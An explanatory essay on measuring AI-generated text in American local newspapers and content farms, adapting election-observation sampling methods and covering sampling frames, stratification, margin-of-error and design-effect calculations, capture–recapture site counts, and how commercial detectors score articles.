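A parallel vote tabulation supports conclusions about polling stations that nobody observed. Observers record the vote count at a random sample of stations and use it to estimate the national result, which they compare with the official one. The Philippine citizens' group NAMFREL pioneered the method in the 1980s. Citizens' groups have carried out more than 170 such tabulations since then, according to *Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports election observers. The NDI now prefers the name in the guide's title because observers also watch how officials run the voting and the count.

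WFD's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), an explainer from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, describes the usual procedure:

1. The organisers obtain an accurate and complete list of polling stations.
2. They select every Nth station on the list within each electoral district.
3. They train observers for those particular stations and hold a full rehearsal some weeks before the vote.
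4. On election day, each observer watches the voting, records the count and reports it.
5. A separate team looks for errors and missing reports, then calculates the estimate and its margin of error.
6. The organisers publish the estimate with their method and an assessment of how the voting went.

Random selection in the second step is essential because stations chosen for being nearby or having a reputation for trouble can't represent the rest, though reports from them may be valuable. The sampling unit is the polling station because the ballot is secret and a station's total is the smallest result outsiders can see.

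Suppose a country has 2,000 polling stations with about 500 votes each. Observers go to every twentieth station, 100 in all, starting from a randomly chosen point on the list. Candidate A's average share of the vote at those stations is 54%, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10 percentage points between stations.

NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* gives the margin of error as

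margin = (s / √n) × z

where s is the standard deviation, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 2.58 for 99%. Here s is 10 points and n is 100 stations, so s / √n is 1 point. The margin is about 2 points at 95% confidence, and A's national share probably lies between 52% and 56%. At 99%, which the NDI describes as standard for elections because a wrong estimate can do so much damage, the range is 51.4% to 56.6%. A has a majority on either calculation.

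Now suppose that A is very popular in the north and unpopular in the south, so that the standard deviation between stations is 20 points. With the same number of stations and the same average, the 99% range widens to between 48.8% and 59.2%, and the observers can no longer be sure of a majority.

The observers sampled 100 stations, which hold about 50,000 votes. The sample should be counted as 100 stations because the voters at each one are neighbours, who tend to vote alike. WFD warns that the calculation has to allow for this. The formula for a simple poll of 50,000 people does not, so its margin of only 0.4 points is too small.

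The method election observers use to sample polling stations can also be used to sample newspapers, with the share of articles that use AI in place of a candidate's share of the vote. An audit that reads 50 articles from each of 100 newspapers covers 5,000 articles, but its estimate of a national figure is much more like one from a sample of 100. AI use also varies greatly between newspapers, from almost nothing at many to every article at the Argonaut, so an audit needs many newspapers to get a narrow margin of error. The size of the country matters much less. An NDI comparison of Canada, Switzerland and the United States found that the United States needed the smallest sample to get within two points of the result, because most of its voters choose between two parties.

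Election observers disagree about how far they can plan for accuracy. NDI tells groups that they typically design for a margin of error of half a percentage point. WFD considers it difficult to set a target before the vote, because nobody yet knows how much polling stations will differ, and prefers to calculate the margin carefully afterwards. A first news audit has the same difficulty, because the team doesn't yet know how much newspapers differ. By the second wave, the team has measured that variation and can use it to plan.

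The method cannot settle a race that is closer than its margin of error. It also can't show that an election was fair, because an accurate estimate may confirm the result of a campaign in which the opposition could not speak freely. And it depends on officials counting the ballots at each station, where the observer copies down a total that others can check. A detector's label is much less certain than a vote total, so randomly sampling newspapers removes one source of error from an audit but not the detector's mistakes.

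### The Global Media Monitoring Project

The Global Media Monitoring Project (GMMP) is the closest of these practices to a repeated news audit. Volunteers in many countries code one day's news, recording who appears in it and in what role, to find out how the media represent women. The idea came from a 1994 conference of activists and researchers in Bangkok. The World Association for Christian Communication (WACC) runs the project, which has held a monitoring day every five years since 1995.

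On 6 May 2025, the seventh monitoring day, volunteers coded 30,049 articles from 94 countries, which featured 58,563 people (WACC, *Who Makes the News?*, 2025). Women made up 26% of the people shown, quoted or discussed in print and broadcast news, and 29% of those on news websites. The print and broadcast figure was nine points higher than in 1995, but only two of those points were gained in the last 15 years (GMMP, 2025).

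Each country's team chooses its own outlets by a common set of rules. GMMP's *Media sampling guide* (2025) sets the number of outlets to code, using a table that groups countries by how many media they have. Teams take national dailies before regional ones, and favour large circulation and a strong reputation for news. They then look for variety in ownership, politics, language and readership. They leave out wire services, blogs and specialist sites.

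The GMMP rules are stricter for websites. Teams should choose sites that at least half of a country's internet subscribers probably visit regularly, and they may take a professional design as a sign of good content. These rules suit a study of the most prominent news, but they would undermine an AI audit. They exclude nearly every local paper and obscure site, where AI text appears to be most common, and a content farm can now get a professional design for almost nothing.

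Each team must also explain why it chose each outlet and describe the day's news. On GMMP's *Contextual Information* form (2025), teams report whether an unusual event could have made the day atypical. In 2025 the choice of a new pope dominated the news in many countries, especially in Latin America, but GMMP still concluded that it was an "ordinary" news day overall.

One day's news may not be typical, and this has affected some past results. Women's share of the people in science and health stories rose by six points between 2020 and 2025, which GMMP treats as a correction after the pandemic pushed women out of that coverage in 2020. An AI audit that collected articles on one day would have a similar problem. If a hurricane were approaching, local sites would publish many automated weather reports, which could raise the measured share of AI use because weather had the highest AI share of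 any topic in the Maryland collection.

The set of countries has also changed. GMMP has data from more than 160 countries across its seven rounds, but 94 took part in 2025. Women's share ranged from 19% in Asia and the Middle East to about 40% in North America, so a change in participating countries could move the world figure even if news coverage stayed the same. The long trend is still fairly convincing, because the share rose slowly over several rounds and then levelled off, which is hard to explain by chance differences in who volunteered.

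The project's main strength is asking the same simple questions for 30 years. An AI audit should do the same, but more often than every five years, since ChatGPT did not even exist five years before the 2025 monitoring day.

### Description and inference

If observers monitor a hand-picked panel of outlets, they can report only what those outlets did, with no sampling error if they read everything the outlets published. A random sample lets them also draw conclusions about outlets they didn't read, but only those on the list from which they drew the sample, called the sampling frame. Auditors have to tell readers which kind of result they are reporting, because a percentage looks the same in both cases.

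The table gives some examples. All the figures are invented except those from Maryland.

| How the team got its material | A claim it can make | A claim it can't make |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 40 newspapers for their size and owners, and read everything | "These 40 papers had AI use in 7% of their articles in March" | "7% of newspaper articles have AI use" |
| Chose the same 40 newspapers, and read a random sample of their articles | "Between 6% and 8% of these papers' articles had AI use" | Anything about a 41st newspaper |
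| Drew 300 newspapers at random from a directory of 5,000 | "Between 5% and 9% of articles in papers in this directory had AI use" | Anything about sites missing from the directory |
| Collected from every newspaper with a working feed, as in Maryland | "Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles from these 1,528 papers" | The rate at papers that have no feed |
| Gathered cases that readers and journalists had noticed | "This happened at these outlets" | Any rate at all |

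A team that chooses its outlets by judgement can still choose articles from them at random and report a margin of error for its findings about those outlets. That margin does not apply to the rest of the press.

Organisations easily slip from describing their sample to generalising from it, often in the headline. In announcing the 2025 results, UN Women stated that women are "just a quarter of those who are seen or heard in the news", but the data cover one day of news from outlets that national teams selected. This is fairly harmless because the teams chose the outlets with the largest audiences, so the claim is roughly about the news most people see. Generalising in the same way about AI use would be much worse. Pangram flagged a far smaller share of articles at large American newspapers than at small ones, so using a panel of leading titles to represent "the press" would put the rate several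 times too low.

A panel of chosen outlets can still be scientific. If it includes every national daily in a country, a random sample would not give a better description of national dailies. A fixed panel can also show changes at particular outlets, which matter to their readers whatever other newspapers do.

According to *Improving electoral integrity with information and communications technology*, standard election observation missions often don't choose polling stations at random, or their observers don't follow the random plan. Their verdicts of "free and fair" therefore rest largely on anecdotal evidence.

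### What observers owe the people they observe

The Venice Commission reminds monitors of their responsibility, since their reports can damage an outlet's reputation. The codes of conduct in the guidelines require observers to stay neutral and refuse gifts from anyone involved in the election. Observers must also disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest, draw conclusions only from evidence that others can verify, and avoid personal or premature comments to the media. They may hold political opinions but must keep them out of the coding. The Venice Commission also wants findings to both be credible and look credible, because a suspicion of bias is enough to make people ignore them.

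The obvious conflict of interest in a news audit concerns the detector, because a company that sells AI detection gains from reports that AI text is everywhere and that only software can find it. The Maryland study had this conflict because it had co-authors from Pangram Labs. That doesn't make the result wrong, and outside teams can test the software, but an audit should state whether the detector's maker designed the study, supplied free access, saw the results early or had any say over publication. A news organisation that audits its competitors should disclose its conflict of interest too.

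Observers also publish their methods. WFD expects organisers of a vote tabulation to be ready to release the results from individual stations and their statistical analysis. For a news audit, the equivalent would be the list of outlets, the coding rules, the detector's version and settings, and the label for every article. Auditors should also release unwelcome or inconclusive results. WFD warns that withholding a credible estimate breeds mistrust, and says that if a race is too close to call, organisers should publish the data that show why.

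The third duty is to state who pays. Brothers and colleagues disclose that a grant from the US State Department funded their guide, and that American, British, Dutch and Swedish government agencies, among others, supported much of the work it describes. UN Women says the European Union funds its programme supporting the GMMP. But WFD advises foreign funders to keep their logos off a vote tabulation, because a government may portray the tabulation as foreign interference. Leaving off a logo is reasonable, but omitting the funder's name from the report would let critics expose the omission later.

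An audit can be impartial and still have an aim. The Global Media Monitoring Project (GMMP) openly calls its work both research and advocacy for gender equality. Readers can allow for that because volunteers follow a standard coding tool, which someone with the opposite politics could apply to the same articles. A group that wants mandatory AI labels can also run a respectable audit, as long as it is open about that goal and fixes its rules before it sees the data.

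### Where the comparison with elections fails

Election monitors can check broadcasts against official rules. In describing the monitoring of all programmes as well as the news, the Venice Commission cites a 2001 Albanian electoral code that barred candidates from presenting programmes. A monitor who saw a candidate hosting a show could report a breach. There is usually no such rule about AI in newspapers, and the researchers in the Maryland disclosure check could find no public AI policy for nearly all the outlets they examined. An audit can report that these papers told readers nothing about AI use, but it usually can't accuse them of breaking a rule, and its language should reflect that.

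Election observers also know in advance when a campaign will end, so they can plan to cover all of it. News coverage has no end date, so auditors have to choose when to collect data. If they choose after seeing the data, they could pick the weeks with the most striking results, or be suspected of doing so. They can avoid this suspicion by setting the collection dates, or a rule for drawing them at random, before the first wave.

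The third difference is that news audits have no complete list to sample from. Election observers can draw a random sample of polling stations because election authorities list them all, and unofficial stations can't open on the morning of the vote. Anyone can start a news site, however, and directories tend to miss new AI-run ones. An audit may therefore draw a perfect random sample from a list that omits the outlets of greatest interest, and its margin of error won't account for the omission.

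Election observers generally need accreditation, which a government can delay or refuse. Auditors can read most published articles without permission, so an outlet can't easily keep them out, although paywalls and technical blocks make collection harder. But election officials who accept observers have some reason to answer their questions, whereas news outlets haven't agreed to be audited, and the reporters whom the Maryland team emailed did not reply.

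Election observers can compare their own vote tabulation with the official result, which can reveal an error in either. Nobody publishes an official count of AI-written articles, so an audit can be checked only against other audits, other detectors or newsroom records, and outsiders rarely see those records.

### Deterring misconduct or moving it elsewhere

Observation may also change what people do. Politicians who know observers will be at one polling station can behave well there and cheat at another. Ichino and Schündeln tested this with a randomised experiment in Ghana (*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, 2012).

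One study examined voter registration before the 2008 general election. A party that wants supporters to vote more than once needs extra names on the register, or turnout will look suspiciously high. The Electoral Commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. This was a sign of a problem, though some of them were people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake.

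The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups and assigned observers at random in two stages. They first grouped constituencies with similar results in the previous election, then picked 13 to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they picked 77 electoral areas, about a quarter of the total, for unannounced visits. The full study covered 868 areas. The two stages let them compare observed areas with unobserved areas in the same constituencies and with areas in constituencies that had no observers.

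On average, the number of registered voters in an area grew by about 26% between 2004 and 2008. Within constituencies that had observers, growth was about 3.5 percentage points smaller in the observed areas than in the others. But each observed area within five kilometres added about 2.7 points to an area's growth. Ichino and Schündeln concluded that party agents had moved some of their would-be registrants to nearby areas, which fits reports of parties driving people to registration centres.

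Observers also seemed to reduce registration growth across whole constituencies. Growth was 4.1 points lower in constituencies with observers than in those without, although this estimate is less certain (p = 0.086). An unobserved area with one observed neighbour was therefore only about 1.4 points below areas in constituencies with no observers. When the researchers did not account for neighbours, they found no clear effect of observers, because displacement had raised registration in the areas used for comparison.

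The evidence is indirect because growth in registration does not prove fraud. An observer's presence could have made citizens feel safer about registering, or made officials more careful and therefore slower. Ichino and Schündeln examined both possibilities and found that neither explained the jump in registration in nearby areas well. They also caution that the constituencies they studied were not a representative sample of Ghana's.

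*Electoral fraud or violence* reports a later experiment at Ghana's 2012 elections, which found less fraud and less violence at polling stations with observers. Where one party dominated, its activists moved fraud to stations without observers, and in competitive areas activists moved violence instead. *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary of the same experiment by the research network EGAP, reports that the overall displacement of fraud was much smaller than the reduction, so observers helped on balance, except in party strongholds, where displacement was very large.

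Newspaper chains resemble political parties in that an owner with dozens of titles can move work between them. If an audit named one title, the owner could have people write that paper's articles and publish the AI-written ones on a sister site. There is no evidence that any owner has done this, and it might not be worth the trouble. It would be easier to change the method. Brothers and colleagues describe how, as scrutiny of election day grew, people who wanted to manipulate elections turned to the months before it. A newsroom could similarly run its AI drafts through software that disguises them, so that an audit would flag a smaller share of articles even though AI use stayed the same.

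The Ghana design suggests a way to test whether auditing one title shifts AI use to others with the same owner. An audit team could tell a random selection of owners that it was watching one of their titles, and tell the other owners nothing. It could then compare the watched titles with their sister titles and with papers whose owners had not been told. If AI use fell at the watched titles and rose at the sister titles, that would point to displacement. If disclosure notices appeared at all of an owner's titles, the audit would have improved disclosure. Because there are few large chains, such a test could detect only a large effect.

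WFD advises organisers not to name the sampled polling stations before election day, because somebody might interfere with them, but to publicise the exercise itself, because fear of exposure deters fraud. They can safely release the station results afterwards. A repeated audit with a fixed panel can't do the same, because naming the outlets after one wave identifies them for the next. One solution is to name the panel and, in each wave, add a fresh random draw of outlets whose names are published only after collection. If AI use falls in the named panel but holds steady in the random draws, the named outlets have probably changed their behaviour because they know they are being monitored.

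## Choosing which outlets and articles to audit

A random sample of outlets has to be drawn from a list, and nobody keeps a complete list of American newspapers. Northwestern University's Local News Initiative comes closest. Its *Methodology* reports 5,419 local papers still publishing at the end of September 2025. The Maryland team started from a longer but rougher list of 6,175 web addresses on onlinenewspapers.com, a public directory.

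This directory, the audit's sampling frame, has about 750 more entries than the population it represents. Some of the extra entries are probably papers that have closed. The Local News Initiative (2023) counted 6,005 local papers two years earlier, so a directory that still included papers that had closed in the past two or three years would be about as long as the Maryland list. Other entries may be publications that Northwestern deliberately excludes, such as business journals, lifestyle magazines, free advertising papers and anything published monthly or every two weeks. The directory can also omit papers, because a small weekly with no website has no web address to list.

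### From 6,175 addresses to 1,528

Russell and colleagues removed every web address that their software couldn't reach or that had no working RSS feed, a file listing a site's latest stories for other software to read. That left 1,528 newspapers, just under a quarter of the list, though an appendix gives 1,560 and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The software visited each newspaper twice a week for three months and could take up to 50 articles a visit, or about 1,300 in all. It took 122 per newspaper on average, or about nine a week.

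Three-quarters of the addresses dropped out, and the paper doesn't separate newspapers that had closed from those that still publish but have no feed. Closed newspapers should be excluded because they publish nothing, but leaving out active ones could push the 9.1% figure up or down.

Audits that collect articles through feeds are likely to miss small weeklies with home-made websites. These papers may use little AI because their owners have no time for new tools, or a lot because they have no reporters left. Missing chains are a bigger concern. A chain usually runs all its sites on the same software, so if that software has no feeds, dozens of titles drop out of the sample together. AI use differs so much between chains that the result depends heavily on which ones are missing.

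Two other features of the method probably push the figure up. The first is the limit of 50 stories per visit, which can miss stories from papers that publish more than about 14 a day. Those papers tend to be large, and large papers use less AI. (The team got some large papers, including the *Washington Post*, from the ProQuest news archive instead.) The second is the feed test. If a newspaper closes and somebody fills its old web address with machine-written stories, the address stays in the directory and passes the test because its feed works, while a struggling weekly with a broken feed fails.

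The newspapers missing from the audit could change the national figure considerably. For a rough calculation, suppose that all 1,528 audited papers are among Northwestern's 5,419 and that every paper publishes the same number of articles. The audit then covered 28% of newspapers. If the other 72% used AI half as often as the audited papers, the national figure would be 5.8%. If they used it twice as often, the figure would be 15.6%. Collecting more articles from the same 1,528 papers would not narrow that range.

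A better design would have the team record whether each dropped address was closed, duplicate, blocked, or working but without a feed. The team would then collect articles by hand from a random sample of perhaps 100 newspapers in the last two groups. Survey researchers do much the same when they follow up with a sample of the people who didn't answer.

### Stratifying by owner, size, language and region

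A simple random draw of 300 newspapers might include eight Boone titles or none, and either would distort the result. The team prevents this by dividing the sampling frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of outlets at random from each.

The groups don't need to be sampled in proportion to their size, as long as the team weights the results afterwards. According to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), around 5,400 papers remain, of which nearly 900 are dailies, defined as papers that publish at least three times a week. Suppose an audit samples 150 dailies and 150 of the other 4,500 papers. Each sampled daily then represents about six papers, and each of the others represents about 30. If AI use averages 5% at the dailies and 9% at the rest, the unweighted average is 7%, but the correct, weighted average is 8.3%, because five in six papers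 are not dailies.

Ownership is the most useful variable for stratifying outlets, because the owner often decides whether to automate. Chains own 53% of American newspapers, and fewer than 15% of dailies are still independent, according to a Courier-Herald report on Northwestern's 2025 figures. An audit should give each of the largest chains its own stratum and group the independents separately.

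Choosing papers by size is hard because circulation figures are poor. The Maryland team took them from the News Deserts Database of the University of North Carolina (UNC) and found a figure for only 776 papers, about half. Northwestern's database isn't much better, since fewer than 10% of its papers pay for an independent audit of their circulation and many of the rest report their own. No standard source tracks online readership for small papers. How often a paper publishes is a cruder measure of size, but Northwestern records it for every paper.

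The sample should be stratified by language because a random draw would contain very few Spanish-language papers, which had some of the highest AI use in the Maryland data. Northwestern's newspaper records list name, place, owner and frequency, but not language, so a team would have to add Northwestern's separate list of ethnic media, which dates from 2020 and which the researchers updated in 2025.

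The state is usually a precise enough measure of an outlet's region. Northwestern's reports use counties, but What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) argues that this fails in Massachusetts, which has 351 cities and towns but barely any county government. A county map may hide a town with no news outlet because a neighbouring town has a strong one. An audit that wanted one outlet per community would have to use towns there.

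Stratifying by ten owner groups, three sizes, two languages and four regions would create 240 combinations, so a sample of 300 papers would average just over one per combination. It is more practical to stratify by owner and size, add a separate Spanish-language group, and account for region by weighting. In a method called raking, the team adjusts the weights until the sample matches the known number of papers in each region, then in each owner group, and repeats until both match.

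Newspapers with missing information should form an "unknown" group. Russell and colleagues found owners for 1,259 newspapers, 82% of their collection. The other 269 may well be unusual, and dropping them would change the population being audited.

The databases can also miss outlets that rely heavily on AI. Northwestern's researchers include a newspaper only if it covers matters such as school boards and county commissions, and they read several editions to check where they can. Their list of digital networks expressly excludes AI-generated content farms. These criteria make sense for a study of where people can get local news, but they might exclude a paper that replaced its reporters with a language model. The wholly AI-written Argonaut might never have entered an audit based on Northwestern's list. An audit team should therefore ask for the rejected titles as well as the accepted ones.

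The two databases also can't be used to check each other. Northwestern built its database partly on the data that UNC collected between 2012 and 2020, so an old mistake may appear in both.

### Which days to sample

A newspaper's output changes through the week. Weekend editions carry more sport, and a Sunday edition may be more than twice the size of Saturday's. Content analysts, who study the media by coding large numbers of articles, account for this with a constructed week. For a three-month wave, a team lists the 13 or so Mondays and picks one at random, then does the same for each other day of the week. The seven dates usually fall in several different weeks, so coverage of a single event, such as a hurricane, is unlikely to dominate the sample.

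Riffe, Aust and Lacy (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Random, Consecutive Day and Constructed Week Sampling*, tested the method on a newspaper after counting all 2,774 local stories it published over 182 days. The true average was 15.2 stories a day, with 24.8 on Sundays and 9.8 on Saturdays. They drew 20 seven-day samples by each of three methods. The highest and lowest sample averages differed by 3.8 stories for constructed weeks, 7.8 for random days and 8.3 for consecutive days. They concluded that one constructed week was enough to represent six months and two were enough for a year, though they tested only one paper and one simple measure.

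Later studies found that the number needed depends on what is being measured.

| Study | Material | Enough to represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Riffe and colleagues | Local stories in one daily | One constructed week for six months |
| Lacy and colleagues | Stories, photographs and graphics in one daily | Nine constructed weeks for five years |
| Hester and Dougall | Stories on an online news aggregator | Two to five constructed weeks for six months |
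| Wang and Riffe | The *New York Times* website | Six random days for a year |
| Parkin and Green | Terrorism stories in the *New York Times* | 20 to 29 constructed weeks for a year |

Lacy, Riffe and colleagues (2001) studied 1,820 issues of the *Lansing State Journal* in *Sample Size for Newspaper Content Analysis in Multi-Year Studies*. They advise sampling more days when a measure is very uneven, meaning its standard deviation is more than half its average. AI use easily meets that definition. If a paper runs 15 stories a day and 9% of them contain AI text, it averages 1.35 such stories a day. Even if that number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is 1.1, or about 80% of the average.

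The two online studies seem to disagree about how many days to sample. Hester and Dougall's *The Efficiency of Constructed Week Sampling for Content Analysis of Online News* (2007) examined Yahoo! News, which gathered stories from elsewhere, while Wang and Riffe's *An Exploration of Sample Sizes for Content Analysis* (2010) covered a single large newsroom. Wang and Riffe warn against applying their six days to other sites, so an audit of hundreds of small papers should follow Hester and Dougall's more demanding result.

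The terrorism study is the closest parallel to AI use because it concerns something scarce. *Terrorism in the News* (Parkin and Green, 2016) examined all 1,097 *New York Times* articles from 1990 that mentioned terrorism, about three a day. Coverage came in bursts, and a sample needed between 140 and 203 days to represent the year properly. An auditor faces the same problem at a large newspaper where under 2% of articles contain AI text. Figures for a single large paper need nearly complete collection, while an average over hundreds of papers needs far fewer days from each because their unusual days largely cancel out.

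Most American newspapers are weeklies, for which the day of the week matters less. Lacy and colleagues cite earlier work that found that picking one issue at random from each month, for 12 a year, was better than picking 14 entirely at random.

Software should collect stories every day, which takes little effort, because they drop off a feed as new ones arrive. Constructed weeks are for the slower work that follows, such as checking pages for disclosures by hand. Two constructed weeks per quarterly wave would come to four in six months, within the range that Hester and Dougall found for online news. Spreading the waves over the year also matters. The Maryland collection ran from mid-June to mid-September, when schools are mostly closed and high school sport has hardly begun, so it reflects a summer mix of stories. The team could also visit feeds at random hours, because at six in the morning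 the latest 50 stories on a busy site may be mostly overnight weather and sports results.

### What 186,507 articles are worth

The 9.1% figure is less precise than it would be if the 186,507 articles were a simple random sample, because they came in batches from 1,528 papers and articles from the same paper resemble each other. The usual formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 0.13 percentage points, which is therefore too small.

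The design effect measures how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of articles per outlet, and ρ (rho) is how alike an outlet's articles are. If ρ is 0, two articles from the same outlet are no more alike than two from different outlets, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, each outlet's articles are either all AI or all human, so a thousand articles from one outlet give no more information than a single article.

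With 122 articles per outlet and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 121 × 0.1, or about 13. The 186,507 articles then carry as much information as about 14,000 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √13, from 0.13 to 0.47 percentage points.

An assumption of 0.1 is probably too kind. The Maryland paper gives the spread needed for a rough estimate, at least for papers with circulations below 100,000. Their average share of AI articles was 8.47%, with a standard deviation of 16.08 points between papers. For a yes-or-no measure such as this, ρ is roughly the variance between outlets divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average share:

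ρ ≈ 0.1608² / (0.0847 × 0.9153) ≈ 0.33

Part of that spread is chance variation at papers with few articles, so 0.3 is a reasonable round figure. The design effect is then about 37, so the collection gives about as much precision as 5,000 independent articles, and the margin of error is 0.8 points. The margin would be wider if the calculation allowed for papers contributing very different numbers of articles, or for similar rates of AI use among papers in the same chain. None of these margins includes the much larger uncertainty about the papers missing from the collection.

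The formula is most useful before an audit begins. Suppose a team can process 6,000 articles, ρ is 0.3 and the true rate is about 9%.

| Design | Design effect | Worth this many independent articles | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 outlets, 100 articles each | 30.7 | 195 | 4.0 points |
| 300 outlets, 20 articles each | 6.7 | 896 | 1.9 points |
| 1,200 outlets, 5 articles each | 2.2 | 2,727 | 1.1 points |

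The same number of articles gives a margin of error nearly four times narrower if the team spreads them over 20 times as many outlets, taking five from each instead of a hundred. But five articles show almost nothing about any one outlet, and each new outlet brings its own technical problems. For a national estimate, 300 outlets with 20 articles each is a decent compromise. A team that wants to name and compare particular outlets needs a hundred articles from each.

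By the same calculation, a follow-up sample of 100 papers without feeds, with 20 articles each, would have a margin of error of about 3.2 points. That is wide, but the sample would easily separate a rate of 4.5% from one of 18%, the two cases that gave national figures of 5.8% and 15.6%.

### Per article, per outlet, per reader

Auditors can average the same data in three ways. Consider three invented papers.

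| Paper | Articles a week | Share with AI use | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National daily | 1,000 | 2% | 2,000,000 |
| Regional daily | 200 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Small-town site | 100 | 60% | 5,000 |

Of the 1,300 articles, 90 (6.9%) contain AI text. Averaging the newspapers' individual rates equally gives 22.3%. Weighting each newspaper by its number of readers, and assuming that they read a typical mix of its stories, gives 2.2%. All three figures are correct. The first is the share of published articles that contain AI text, the second is the expected share at a newspaper picked at random, and the third is the expected share among the articles an average reader reads.

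The 9.1% from Maryland is an average per article, so it gives most weight to the newspapers with the most articles in their feeds. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards regional and local titles. Their figures that count each newspaper once are the right measure of AI use across newsrooms. An average weighted by readership would almost certainly be lower, because newspapers with large circulations had much less AI text, but nobody can calculate it properly from the old print circulation figures.

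French publishers have done more to measure audiences, though for AI-generated sites rather than newspapers. GESTE (2025), the French trade body for online publishers, worked with the audience measurement company Médiamétrie and the technology news site Next. They found that the AI-generated sites they tracked had a combined 15.7 million visitors a month, nearly a quarter of the French population and about as many as a top-ten news brand. More than three-quarters of the visits came through Google.

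Visitor counts can include people who clicked once and left. In a follow-up, GESTE (2026) reported that these sites were growing strongly, but that their visitors viewed a third as many pages as visitors to traditional media and spent less time on each. The sites' share of visitors would therefore overstate their share of people's reading. Auditors who report an average per reader should specify whether they count people, pages or minutes. Pages are the closest match to a measure based on articles.

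### Content farms, which have no list

Newspaper directories miss most content farms, so researchers have to search for them. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who writes for Next, began in early 2024 when Google Alerts sent him to news sites he had never heard of, with journalists who didn't exist. He had found 4,000 sites, at least 100 of them in English, when Press Gazette published *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*. By July 2026 he had identified more than 15,000 in French, according to Jordaan's *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (2026). Fewer than 300 operators run most of them.

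The count nearly quadrupled, but the number of sites may have grown by less, because Manach kept looking and got better at finding them. The increase includes both new sites and older ones he had missed.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has a much lower total. In March 2026 it reported finding more than 3,000 AI content farms, using Pangram to scan sites and its analysts to check them (NewsGuard, 2026). The technology site The Decoder reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. At that pace it would have passed 5,000 by the autumn.

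Manach counted five times as many sites in one language as NewsGuard counted overall. Part of the gap comes from how they define such sites. NewsGuard lists a site only if it meets all four of its criteria, the first of which is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content. The rest of the gap is probably due to where each of them looked. NewsGuard also sells its list. It uses the same detector as the Maryland audit, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

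Content farms should stay out of the newspaper average because they publish so much that the result would depend mainly on how many of them the team happened to find. A site that publishes 50 articles a day would have produced 4,650 during the Maryland collection, which gathered an average of 122 from each newspaper. Ten such sites, all machine-written, would have raised the share of flagged articles from 9.1% to 27% if the team had collected all their articles.

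Investigators usually find content farms by **snowball search**. They start with a few known sites and use links, shared advertising accounts, shared source code or the same invented author to find others, then repeat the process with each new site until they run out of clues. This suits farms because their operators link their own sites together to raise them in search results. It works badly for a site that stands alone, and the outcome depends on the starting points. An investigator who begins with French sites that appear in Google will mostly find more of those. Since no site has a known chance of being found, a snowball total supports only a minimum estimate of how many sites existed.

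Capture–recapture goes further and estimates how many sites nobody found. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For websites, two teams search separately and compare lists. If the first finds n₁ sites, the second finds n₂, and b sites are on both lists, then

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / b

Suppose one team finds 600 sites through search alerts, another finds 500 through advertising records, and 150 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's sites, so it presumably found about a quarter of all sites, which puts the total at about 2,000. Together the teams found 950, so they missed about 1,050. Allowing only for chance, the total is between roughly 1,770 and 2,230.

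That range holds only if the two searches are independent and every site is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. A site that ranks high on Google also earns more from advertising, so it will tend to turn up on both lists and make the estimate too low. If the overlap were 300 instead of 150, the estimate would fall to 1,000, just 200 more than the teams had already found. The estimate can also be far too high, as it would be if Manach's French list were compared with a mostly English one and the overlap were tiny. Both teams have to cover the same language, use the same definition and search in the same few weeks, since hundreds of sites may open every month.

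A third search by a different method lets the team check whether any two of the lists overlap more than expected. Counting operators rather than sites also helps. If 300 operators run 15,000 sites, each has about 50, and a search that finds one of an operator's sites will soon find the others, so the sites are not found independently. Operators are closer to independent, and there are few enough of them for an investigator to check each match by hand. However, an operator who uses separate companies and hosting for each network will still look like several.

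## Estimating AI use with detection software

After drawing a sample, researchers use detectors to find the AI text in it because nobody can read 186,507 articles by hand. Detectors make mistakes, but researchers can measure how often and correct their estimate of the total.

### How Pangram scores an article

Pangram is a neural network trained on labelled examples to tell human text from AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) attributes Pangram's accuracy partly to hard negative mining, in which the company looks for human texts that the model wrongly flags as AI, adds them to the training examples along with newly generated AI text, and retrains the model.

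NeurIPS (2026), a large AI research conference that used Pangram to check submitted papers, explains how version 3.3.2 of the software scores a document. The software splits the text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each one a probability of containing AI text. Any window above 0.75 counts as AI, and the document's score is the percentage of windows that do. For example, if a 900-word article has three windows with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.92, only the third counts as AI, so the score is 33% and the label is "mixed".

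The method is coarse for news because the average article in the University of Maryland collection was about 600 words long, or only two or three windows of this size. NeurIPS also warns that a score of 100% means only that every window appears to contain AI text, not that AI wrote every word.

GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies, because language models tend to produce predictable wording. Binoculars, a free detector, compares the predictions of two language models.

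### Who has tested the detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), two University of Chicago researchers, ran a careful independent test of detection software in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each one. With the threshold at 0.5, GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones, depending on the model that wrote them. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed up to 37% of the AI ones. A free detector based on an older model, RoBERTa, flagged 95% of the human passages.

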